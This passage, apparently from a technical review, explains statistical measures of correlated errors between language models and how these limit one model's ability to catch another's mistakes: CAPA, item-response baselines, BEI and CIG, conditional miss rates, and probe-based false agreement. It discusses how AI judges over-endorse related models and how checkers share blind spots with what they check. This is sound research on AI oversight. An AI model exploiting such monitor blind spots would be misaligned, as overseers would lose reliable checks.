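Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested the assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, using 38 models. On benchmarks with fixed options, two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread predicts. CAPA is therefore higher than a score whose chance level is based on how often other models' wrong answers match on the same questions. The two scores still ranked pairs of models almost identically, so the assumption affects the level of CAPA much more than the comparison between pairs.

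How much this changes the CAPA score depends on the models' accuracy. For A and B, raising the chance that two wrong answers match from one third to 0.8 lowers CAPA only from 0.33 to 0.32, because they would be expected to fail together on just 5 questions by chance. But two models with 50% accuracy that fail independently, and whose wrong answers match 60% of the time, get a CAPA of 0.10 when they should score 0. If tempting options attract weak and strong models equally, the one-third assumption inflates the scores of weak models most, so it would not by itself make similarity rise with capability. That trend could still be partly due to the questions, if the few that strong models miss are those with the most tempting wrong options.

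Models may also choose certain positions more often, such as the first option, regardless of content. For this reason, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* replaces the flat one-third baseline with one that preserves how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong.

Some shared "errors" are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an early study of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, found that every pair chose the same wrong option more often than they would if wrong answers were spread evenly across the options. Of the seven questions on which at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, six had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. The hardest questions in the Colombian test include some that refer to a document the models never received, and one with an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". Faulty questions are a small part of either test, but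 they can make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, because strong models make few real ones. Anyone using these measures on strong models should read the shared wrong answers before treating them as blind spots.

### Beyond multiple choice

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, whereas people usually ask models for free text. Goel and colleagues suggest a version of CAPA for short free-text answers. It counts exact matches and treats the chance of two unrelated wrong answers matching as zero, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

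Comparing wrong answers to questions without answer options requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. On two of them, the models were right but had written the answer in a different form. On another, all four gave an enthalpy per mole where the key gave it per gram. The models also made real mistakes in common. On a problem about a rotating object, all four set up the accelerating phase in the same way and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, even though the problem had no answer options to choose from.

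For numerical estimates, researchers can compare the size and direction of errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* does this for 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The models tended to overestimate and underestimate the same quantities. Their average errors per question correlated at about 0.65 after the influence of a few extreme questions was limited. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the shared error by only about 5%, so wrong reference answers were not the main cause.

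When a checker only approves or rejects another model's work, CAPA calculated from its verdicts gives no more information than error consistency, as on any two-option question. The checker's choice of wrong answer matters only if it solves the problem itself and then compares its answer with the other model's.

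## What independence is measured against

Error consistency, phi and CAPA all compare two models with a hypothetical pair that is equally accurate and fails independently. For A and B, that baseline predicts 5 joint failures, but there were 30. An analyst who knows which 125 questions are hard would predict 30, so the excess of 25 disappears. Both calculations use the same answers and differ only in the independence baseline.

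Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that nobody can measure excess agreement without making such a choice. "Monoculture" is the usual word for a situation in which many models produce much the same output. Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one of the two studies whose results the paper re-examines. The other is the work that introduced CAPA. The argument has four steps:

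1. A claim that models agree too much compares their agreement with some expected amount.
2. The expected amount comes from a baseline, and the analyst decides which causes of agreement the baseline includes. Accuracy is one candidate and question difficulty is another. Specialization is a third, because models that share a strength in mathematics will tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.
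3. Nobody can observe difficulty directly. Analysts infer it from the answers, so a question counts as hard if many of the models in the study got it wrong.
4. The estimate of difficulty therefore depends on which models and questions the analyst included, and so does any excess agreement left over after adjusting for it.

A pair of models therefore has no single true amount of excess agreement, although a raw count, such as 30 joint failures on a particular test, doesn't depend on a baseline. Some researchers avoid a statistical baseline by comparing models with people, but they then have to choose which people.

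### Item response theory

To include difficulty in the baseline, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, which psychometricians developed for analyzing exams. The version in their experiments gives each model an ability, θ, and each item two numbers, a and d:

P(model is right on item) = Φ(a × θ + d)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns any number into a probability: Φ(−1) is 0.16, Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84. The parameter d is called difficulty, although a higher d makes the item easier. The parameter a, called discrimination, controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Once these values are fixed, the theory treats the models' results on each item as independent.

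Suppose half the questions on a test are easy (d = 1) and half are hard (d = −1), with a = 1 throughout. One model has an ability of 0 and a stronger one has an ability of 1.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model is wrong | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| Stronger model is wrong | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| Both are wrong | 0.4% | 42% | 21% |

A baseline that uses only the two models' overall error rates predicts that both models will fail on 13% of questions (0.50 × 0.26). The actual rate is 21%, even though the models' errors are independent on each question.

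An analyst fits the theory to real answers by finding the abilities and item parameters that make the observed results most likely. Subtracting the predicted probability of success from each result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) then leaves a residual. If two models' residuals are positively correlated across items, the models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict. Jo and colleagues use this residual correlation as their measure of excess agreement.

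### Adding difficulty removes most of the excess

In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues compared four baselines on the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used: HELM, with 72 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's, with 451 models and 11,994 questions. Two baselines came from the earlier studies. The other two were item response models, one that gave every question the same difficulty and one that let difficulty vary.

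Most pairs of AI models appeared strongly correlated under the first three baselines. Under the fourth, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The two item response models differ only in whether difficulty varies, so the reduction comes from accounting for difficulty. Engineers had similarly concluded that separately written programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

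The main analysis treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the option if it is correct or avoiding it if it is wrong. This turned HELM's questions into 56,168 items. A wrong option that many models choose counts as a difficult item, so this baseline can account for the popularity of particular wrong options as well as the difficulty of questions. The results changed little when Jo and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole questions as items.

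On its own, the experiment suggests that the models on HELM are much less alike than earlier work found, but its difficulty estimates come from the same models it compares.

### Similar models hide their own likeness

The problem appears in a crude version of the procedure, where an analyst has only A and B and judges each question's difficulty by how many of the two got it wrong. Suppose neither was wrong on 880 questions, one was wrong on 90, and both were wrong on 30. If errors were independent within each group, the analyst would expect 30 joint failures among the questions both got wrong and about 16 among those one got wrong, or 46 in all. The actual number is 30, so A and B appear to share fewer failures than independent models would. If B were an exact copy of A, the analyst would classify 900 questions as easy and 100 as impossible, and would find no excess agreement.

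With 72 models, each has far less influence on the difficulty estimates, but some of the effect remains. Fitting adjusts each item's parameters until the residuals on that item roughly cancel out, which pushes the average correlation a little below zero. The slightly negative correlations on HELM are therefore poor evidence that any models complement each other.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment keeps the baseline that includes difficulty and changes the set of models. On HELM, they began with only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, and then added other developers' models in stages. They did the same on ACSIncome, a task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 57 models they trained themselves. These were 40 random forests (each combining many decision trees), 15 small neural networks and 2 logistic regressions.

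Jo and colleagues found no clear correlation when they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, or when they analyzed the random forests alone. In both cases, the fitted difficulty estimates were very low or very high for many items, which accounted for the agreement. As they added more varied models, the estimates became less extreme and correlations appeared within the original group. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure in the groups of models where it exists.

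They also prove that if the models or the items are too much alike, quite different sets of abilities and difficulties predict almost the same answers, so the right set cannot be determined from the data. The bound on this ambiguity is inversely proportional to the square root of a measure of variety, so four times the variety halves the bound.

However, the choice of which models to add also affects the result. In the last stage on ACSIncome, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models that succeed at random and find every item equally hard. Enough of these models would make the difficulty estimates nearly equal across items, which would bring the baseline close to one that uses accuracy alone. Models related only through item difficulty would then appear correlated. An analyst can therefore reduce excess agreement by studying a narrow group of models or increase it by adding unusual ones,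 and has to justify the choice on other grounds.

### A rich enough baseline removes any dependence

A baseline could include factors other than difficulty. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of joint successes and failures among any number of models, the models' results are independent conditional on some hidden factor.

To prove this for models A and B, we can sort the questions into four types: those both get right, those only A gets wrong, those only B gets wrong, and those both get wrong. Within each type, both results are certain, so the product rule holds. For the last type, the probability that both are wrong is 1 × 1 = 1. With m models, at most 2^m types are enough. This baseline fits the results perfectly but doesn't explain them, because it only restates the table.

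Other baselines lie between this one and accuracy alone. An analyst can give each model several abilities, or dimensions, and weight them differently for each item. Adding a dimension never worsens the best possible fit. Jo and colleagues fitted up to 64 dimensions, nearly the number of models in HELM, and the remaining correlations shrank toward zero on both leaderboards.

Independence can also be measured conditional on the individual item. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, asked eight model setups to judge whether responses to 20 prompts were unsafe, and repeated each query 100 times. For a fixed prompt, the correlation between two setups' answers was between −0.10 and 0.15. Across prompts, the correlation between the same answers reached 0.69. When the prompt is fixed, the only variation left is the randomness in each model's sampling, and there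 is no reason for that randomness to be correlated between separate models.

Adding a second dimension to the baseline may hide shared weaknesses that matter to the user of a checker. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that a single ability score ranks models in the same order on every item. They instead placed 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions on a two-dimensional map, where a model does better on the items near it. A set of questions about following directions split into two clusters on the map, one with the 145 questions whose answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose answer is "Yes". If two models both do badly when the right answer is "No", a baseline built on this map would treat their joint failures as expected, even though a checker with that weakness would still miss the errors.

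For these reasons, Jo and colleagues want the choice of baseline to come from theory and not from whatever fits best. Their guidelines ask evaluators to:

- choose a varied and representative set of models and questions, using what is known about developers and architectures;
- decide in advance which sources of agreement the baseline may explain away, and justify the decision;
- repeat the analysis with every baseline they consider reasonable;
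- look for an interpretable cause if the results disagree.

### Difficulty or a shared blind spot

Following their own guidelines, Jo and colleagues fitted two abilities per model on HELM and found that the models fell along a single line that closely followed accuracy. One ability therefore describes the models well, but they may be too similar for any other pattern to show. Jo and colleagues do not claim that HELM's models are independent.

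On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters matched the models' contributors, families and development methods better than they matched specialization. Accuracy by question type did not support the idea that some models were better at mathematics and others at reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard contains some monoculture. They reject a baseline with two abilities for this leaderboard because the extra ability would absorb the influence of shared origin that they were trying to detect.

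This finding limits how far anyone can use the paper to dismiss shared errors. Its first experiment shows that difficulty can account for most of the excess agreement, but not that it does. If every model learned the same misconception from the same public text, they would all miss the questions that depend on it, and the fit would assign those questions high difficulty. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) makes a similar point about a single model, whose errors reflect both an item's difficulty and the model's own weaknesses.

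One way around this problem is to measure difficulty without using the models' results, for example from the text of the question or from how well people answered it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* includes a limited test of this kind. Its models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and part of their error varied with the size of the true answer. After removing that trend and limiting the influence of extreme items, the study still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between models. Answer size is only a rough proxy for difficulty, but adjusting for it left most of the shared error in place.

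*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compares models with two extremes. In a strict monoculture, all models make the same decisions, so a person rejected by one is rejected by all. Under "multiplicity", equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which model decides. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt, and found that the results lay between the two. The models were noticeably similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions. The same models can therefore seem similar or diverse, depending on whether they are compared with independent models or identical ones.

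### Leaving the tested pair out

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, avoid part of the circularity when they adjust for difficulty. To test a pair of models, they define a question's difficulty as the share of the *other* models that failed on it, so the pair can't make a question look hard by failing on it together. This does not help if the other models have the same blind spot.

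For each model, they use logistic regression to estimate the probability of failure, p, at each level of difficulty, D. Their Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) then compares actual joint failures with the number expected from models that are independent given difficulty:

BEI = average over questions of (1 − D)^w × (joint failure − p(A) × p(B))

Here "joint failure" is 1 if both models are wrong and 0 otherwise. The factor in front gives more weight to easy questions. With w = 1, a question that 90% of the other models got right has nine times the weight of one that 10% got right. Kuai and colleagues reason that two models that both fail on an easy question probably share a blind spot, whereas success on a hard question may only show that a model is capable.

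A second score, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), covers the choice of wrong answer. It again uses the other models, this time to estimate how attractive each wrong option is. If their wrong answers are split 80%, 10% and 10% among three options, two unrelated models that both fail would match with probability c = 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. With an even split, c would be 0.33. The score is

CIG = average over questions of −log(c) × (match − c)

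where questions that the two models did not both fail contribute nothing. A match adds 0.14 in the uneven case and 0.73 in the even one, so two models get little credit for falling for the same popular trap. This is a more careful baseline than CAPA's, which assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive.

Kuai and colleagues applied both scores to 18 models from six families, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro. To test for significance, they simulated models that fail independently given difficulty and corrected for the number of pairs tested. The pair with the highest value on both scores was Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Other high BEI values were mostly between Llama and Qwen models, while CIG also linked models from competing developers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet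 4.6 with GPT-5. Adjusting for difficulty therefore did not remove all the dependence, even between models from different companies.

Kuai and colleagues then tested whether the scores, which they had calculated from biology and psychology questions, predict which models a judge is too lenient toward. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B judged the other models' answers to 1,000 questions on law and business. Over-endorsement was the judge's overall precision (the share of approved answers that are right) minus its precision for one particular model. For example, a judge over-endorses a model by 10 points if 90% of all the answers it approves are right, but only 80% of those it approves from that model are. Kuai and colleagues repeated the test with the same scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options, using the 14 models that were still available.

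| Measure of dependence between judge and model | Rank correlation with over-endorsement, MMLU-Pro | The same, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation (phi) | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Mutual information of the errors | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Joint failures as a share of questions either failed | 0.43* | 0.28 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Residual correlation after adjusting for difficulty | 0.15 | −0.06 |
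| BEI | 0.51* | 0.44* |
| CIG | 0.52* | 0.46* |

Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 5% level. BEI and CIG did best on both benchmarks. Scores from multiple-choice questions on biology and psychology carried over to open mathematics problems.

These results warrant caution, though, because three judges and 18 models give at most 54 pairs to compare, and the pairs are not independent of one another. The result for BEI also depends on the weight w, so the analyst's choices matter as much here as they did in Jo and colleagues' experiments. On MATH-500, the correlation is 0.44 with w = 1, 0.03 with no weighting and 0.28 with w = 2, and only the first is significant.

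Accuracy may also account for part of the relationship. A weak model produces more wrong answers, so a judge that treats all models alike will still tend to have lower precision on that model's work. BEI is not divided by its maximum, so it can be higher when models make many errors. A weak model could therefore have both a high BEI and high over-endorsement without any special relationship to the judge. Phi, which accounts for error rates, barely correlated with over-endorsement. Comparing equally accurate models would separate the two explanations.

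Finally, Kuai and colleagues used the scores to combine the three judges' verdicts. They gave each judge a weight that rose with its accuracy and fell with its dependence on the other judges and on the model under review. They set the parameters on 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

| Way of combining three judges | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.7% | 87.0% |
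| Weights based on accuracy | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Weights based on accuracy and dependence | 88.2% | 89.6% |

Weighting the judges by accuracy alone gained 3.4 percentage points of accuracy over a majority vote. Adding the dependence scores increased that gain to 3.5 points and raised precision by 0.5 points, which is very little on 500 questions. The scores might be more useful with a larger panel, because three judges leave little room to exploit differences in dependence.

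### Explaining joint failures and predicting them

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know why two models fail together should adjust for question difficulty, ideally using estimates from a varied set of models that excludes the pair, or from a source other than models. The reason they fail together also affects the remedy, because questions that are hard for every model need a better model or a person to answer them.

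Someone who wants to know whether B will catch A's errors should not adjust for question difficulty. In the terms of Jo and colleagues' guidelines, joint failure on hard questions is part of what this user needs to measure. In the example, the adjustment leaves no excess joint failure. A user who took that to mean ordinary independence would expect B to fail on about 5 of A's 100 errors, but B fails on 30.

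Kuai and colleagues' correlations do not settle this point. Neither residual correlation, which adjusts for difficulty, nor unadjusted phi predicted over-endorsement, and the two scores that did both use some adjustment. But their test measured which models a judge favors relative to its own average, not how many errors it misses. The case for leaving difficulty in is arithmetic, because a joint failure goes uncaught whether or not the baseline predicted it.

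Khalaf and colleagues report results consistent with this. Where most of the recorded answers to a prompt were wrong, asking the same models again tended to reinforce the mistake, even though repeated answers are independent given the prompt. They also show that adding a model can reduce the average error rate by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the new model's answer adds about the correct label beyond the prompt and the other models' answers. I is zero for a model that only repeats the others, even if it is highly accurate.

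Users of a checker still need to consider difficulty if their own questions are harder or easier than those in the test. In the example, 12.5% of the questions are hard. If half of a user's questions were hard and the models' error rates within each group stayed the same, A would be wrong on about 31% of the user's questions and both models would be wrong on 12%. B would then fail on 38% of A's errors instead of 30%. Users can make this calculation for their own mix if the evaluator reports joint failures separately for easy and hard questions.

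## How often a checker misses what the other model gets wrong

B fails on 30% of A's errors. This figure is B's conditional miss rate, the chance that the checking model fails on an item, given that the checked model failed on it. It equals the joint failure rate, which is the share of all items on which both models are wrong, divided by the checked model's error rate:

conditional miss rate of B = joint failure rate / e(A) = 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30

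Older work on combining classifiers calls the joint failure rate "double fault". Kuncheva and Whitaker point out that accurate teams tend to have low values, so it measures accuracy as well as diversity. That is a drawback in a pure measure of diversity, but it is useful for choosing a checker, where the main concern is how many errors will get through. For a fixed model A, both rates rank the candidate checkers in the same order.

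B counts as failing here whenever its own answer is wrong, including on the 6 joint failures where the two models chose different wrong options.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many errors A made, not on the size of the test. With 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%. If A had made only 10 errors and B had shared 3 of them, it would run from about 7% to 65%. Because a strong model makes few errors, the test must be large or difficult, as with error consistency.

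### How accuracy and error correlation combine

Rearranging the formula for phi, the error correlation, gives

joint failure rate = e(A) × e(B) + phi × √( e(A) × (1 − e(A)) ) × √( e(B) × (1 − e(B)) )

The two square roots are the standard deviations of the error indicators, which are 0.30 for A and 0.218 for B. The joint failure rate is therefore 0.005 + 0.38 × 0.30 × 0.218, or about 0.03. The first term, the product of the error rates, is the independence term. The second is the correlation term, which accounts for 25 of the 30 joint failures.

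Dividing everything by e(A) gives the conditional miss rate:

conditional miss rate of B = e(B) + phi × √( e(B) × (1 − e(B)) ) × √( (1 − e(A)) / e(A) )

The last factor grows as A becomes more accurate. With B's error rate at 5% and phi at 0.38, B misses 22% of A's errors if A is wrong on 20% of items, but 41% if A is wrong on only 5%. Fewer errors get through in total in the second case, but at the same error correlation, B is a less effective check on the more accurate model.

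The error rates also limit the joint failure rate, whatever the correlation:

max(0, e(A) + e(B) − 1) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ min(e(A), e(B))

The upper limit holds because joint failures cannot outnumber the errors of the more accurate model. The lower limit is above zero only when the error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if two models are each wrong on 60% of items, they must both be wrong on at least 20%.

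B makes only 50 errors, so it can miss at most half of A's 100, however much their errors overlap. A's 100 errors could include all 50 that B makes, so A could miss all of B's errors when it checks B.

### Checking works better in one direction

A gets 100 items wrong, B gets 50 wrong, and they fail together on 30. B is right on 70% of the items A gets wrong, but A is right on only 40% of the items B gets wrong, because the 30 joint failures are a larger share of B's errors than of A's. The conditional miss rates, 30% for B and 60% for A, would be equal only if the models were equally accurate or never failed together.

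Symmetric scores such as error consistency, phi, CAPA and the joint failure rate cannot show this difference, because they stay the same when the models swap roles. Tieman and Markou use another symmetric measure, the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is. For A and B it is 30/120, or 25%, which is lower than either conditional miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues report "coverage", the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes. Here it is 40%, which measures how well A checks B but gives little information about how well B checks A.

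*Classifier Combination for Improved Lexical Disambiguation* (Brill and Wu, 1998) compared four programs that label every word in a text with its part of speech, using about 265,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal*. It measured how often each program was right when another was wrong. The simplest program, which gave each word its most common label, made 17,856 errors, and the most accurate one made 8,400. The accurate program was right on 69.4% of the words the simple one got wrong, while the simple program was right on 34.9% of the words the accurate one got wrong.

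### A less correlated checker can miss more

Suppose a third model, C, is wrong on 300 of the 1,000 questions and shares 40 of those errors with A. If their errors were independent, A and C would share 30, so their error correlation is only 0.07, compared with 0.38 for A and B.

| Checker of A | Error rate | Error correlation with A | A's errors it misses | Its errors where A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
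| B | 5% | 0.38 | 30 of 100 | 20 |
| C | 30% | 0.07 | 40 of 100 | 260 |

C is much less like A than B is, but C misses more of A's errors than B does. Even if C's errors were unrelated to A's, C would miss 30 of them, as many as B does. C would also dispute 260 correct answers, while B would dispute 20.

The last column matters because a checker can achieve a low miss rate by objecting to everything. When a checker only accepts or rejects, evaluators should therefore separate the bad items it accepts from the good items it rejects. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, did this for 28 models that judged facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Among open-weight models from different families, the correlation was about the same on average for good items (0.58) and bad ones (0.60). These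 are correlations between underlying scores inferred from the votes, so they are not comparable with phi. The two correlations could differ for individual pairs, so a single figure may misstate how often a given pair accepts the same bad item.

### Two models judging the same false claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured this kind of joint failure in November 2026. They call it false agreement, which is the share of false claims that both models accept. Their 15 open-weight models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets:

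- Geometry of Truth has short factual statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia."
- TruthfulQA pairs questions that invite popular misconceptions with possible answers.
- BoolQ combines a passage with a yes-or-no question about it.
- RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- IMDB pairs film reviews with claims about whether they are positive or negative.

The researchers took each model's own answer from the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression. Comparing every pair of models on each available dataset gave 498 cases.

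Many models answered "Yes" too readily, and at their ordinary thresholds two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims. To make the comparison fairer, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold so that its answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. The identity then shows where the remaining difference comes from:

| | Independence term | Correlation term | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
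| Answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Reading activations made the checkers more accurate but not more independent. The probes share fewer errors because they make fewer errors, so almost all of the improvement is in the independence term, and the correlation term barely changes. The error correlation itself was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched answers, a difference that chance could explain. For logistic probes, it was 0.12 higher than for the answers.

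Some of the gain probably comes from training the probes on labeled claims, since the models answered without that training. Training both probes on the same claims could also make their errors more alike. When Gorbett and colleagues trained them on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes, and false agreement stayed about the same. The gain also varied by dataset. Mass-mean probes roughly halved false agreement on TruthfulQA, from 21.0% to 10.2%, but did slightly worse than the models' answers on BoolQ.

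On average, the less accurate probe in a pair caught 39% of the other's errors with logistic probes and 43% with mass-mean probes, so its conditional miss rate on false claims was about 60%. The more accurate probe would miss a smaller share of its partner's errors, because the partner makes more of them, but the paper treats pairs as unordered and does not report this rate.

### Pairing models from different families

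Using models from different families did reduce error correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 with logistic ones. But two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Leaving them out gives a better comparison:

| | Same family | Different families |
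|---|---|---|
| **Mass-mean probes** | | |
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Independence term | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Correlation term | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| **Logistic probes** | | |
| Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Independence term | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Correlation term | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| False agreement | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Only about half of false agreement comes from the correlation term, so a modest fall in correlation reduces false agreement by at most about one percentage point. That reduction appeared with only one type of probe and was not statistically significant when the researchers compared models of similar size. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models a user picks matters far more than whether they share a family.

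Picking the least correlated pair did not work well either. On Geometry of Truth, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, while the best pair had 0.6%. On BoolQ, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. As with C in the invented example, the least correlated pairs contained weaker models.

Other studies also find that sharing a family has a small or uncertain effect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. After adjusting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai could not distinguish the effect of a shared family on bad items from zero. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM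 Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure in which an auditor model checks the evidence that other models quote for and against a claim. Using an auditor from another family did not make the procedure's verdicts more independent of a separate judge's verdicts.

Some evidence supports mixing model families. *LLMs as a Jury* found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Panels with lower correlation tended to gain more from combining their answers. Most of the drop in correlation comes from using a second model, and only 0.05 comes from using a different family. The study also compared panels whose members had the same average accuracy. Diversity should help most in that comparison, because only the correlation term can change.

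Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had been more hopeful about diversity. They predicted whether a model's answer was wrong from the probability that a second model, the checker, assigned to it. On the MMLU knowledge test, checkers of the same size from other families predicted errors as well as much stronger checkers did. However, all the same-size pairs came from different families, so the experiment could not show how much changing family helped. On TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers, stronger checkers did better, and one pair with almost equal accuracy did worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal fails when the checker shares the other model's gaps in knowledge.

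### A minimum that needs no labels

All the rates so far require known answers. Gorbett and colleagues find a minimum for false agreement without known answers by presenting models with a claim and its opposite. This minimum, which they call the consistency floor, is the share of claim pairs on which both models accept both claims.

In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of these 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model flips, meaning it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If only one model flips, the other contradicts itself by accepting both claims, but this proves only that model's error. If both flip, neither contradicts itself.

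No method can guarantee a higher minimum from these answers alone without assumptions about which claims are true. The only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim. Suppose both models accept only the true claim in 80 of the remaining 90 pairs. A user without labels would know only that false agreement is between 6% and 90%.

The floor accounts for less of the false agreement when models are more consistent. At the models' ordinary thresholds, it accounted for 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, largely because models that answer "Yes" too often also contradict themselves often. After Gorbett and colleagues matched the thresholds to those of the probes, it accounted for 30% to 78%. For mass-mean probes on BoolQ, it accounted for only 5%, and both probes flipped in 73% of their shared errors. These probes were trained on both claims in each pair,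 which encouraged consistent answers. A low floor is therefore not evidence that two models rarely fail together.

The floor also does not count true claims that both models reject, and it is reliable only if the claims in each pair are logical opposites. If both claims are true, two models that rightly accept both will appear to share an error. Gorbett and colleagues could build the pairs mechanically for four of their datasets but had to leave out TruthfulQA, whose answers are not logical opposites. In everyday use, someone would have to write or generate the opposing claims.

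### Finding the shared errors

The floor shows that shared errors exist, but a reviewer also needs to know which claims to examine. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both probes accepted. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

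| Method | Labels needed besides those for the probes | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, same dataset | From that dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector, unseen dataset | From the other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | None | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The mass-mean detector was useful within a dataset. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the tenth of claims it ranked highest were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On Geometry of Truth, a reviewer who checked that tenth would find 78% of the false agreements.

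The results were much less reliable on unseen datasets. The share found on Geometry of Truth fell to 38%, and in 67 of 428 cases the mass-mean detector ranked claims worse than chance. It still did well on IMDB, with an AUROC of 0.83. The researchers also retrained the probes for this test, so the drop may come partly from the probes. Reviewing the claims on which the less certain probe was least confident worked better than using a detector trained on other datasets.

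The detector did slightly better with the better model's activations alone than with both models' activations. Among claims that both mass-mean probes had accepted, the more accurate logistic probes were best at separating the false ones from the true ones, with an AUROC of 0.90, even though they were trained only on labels for whether each claim was true. This suggests that using a more accurate checker is a better way to find shared errors than using a special method to compare two weaker ones.

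### Fixed claims and another model's work

In these experiments, both models judged claims that neither had written. A model that reviews A's work has to catch A's own mistakes, and it often reads A's reasoning before deciding. Gorbett and colleagues did not test that setting, but they note that errors may be more strongly correlated there. The checker's miss rate can also depend heavily on which model wrote the work. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), one model rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong mathematical solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's.

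## Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied whether separately written programs fail independently long before language models checked one another. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, the vote keeps most of them out of the final output.

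*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how some safety-critical systems of the 1980s used two versions of a program. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways switched signals around Gothenburg to red when two programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating matching outputs as correct. A user who trusts an answer because a second AI model agrees with it makes the same assumption, that the two fail independently.

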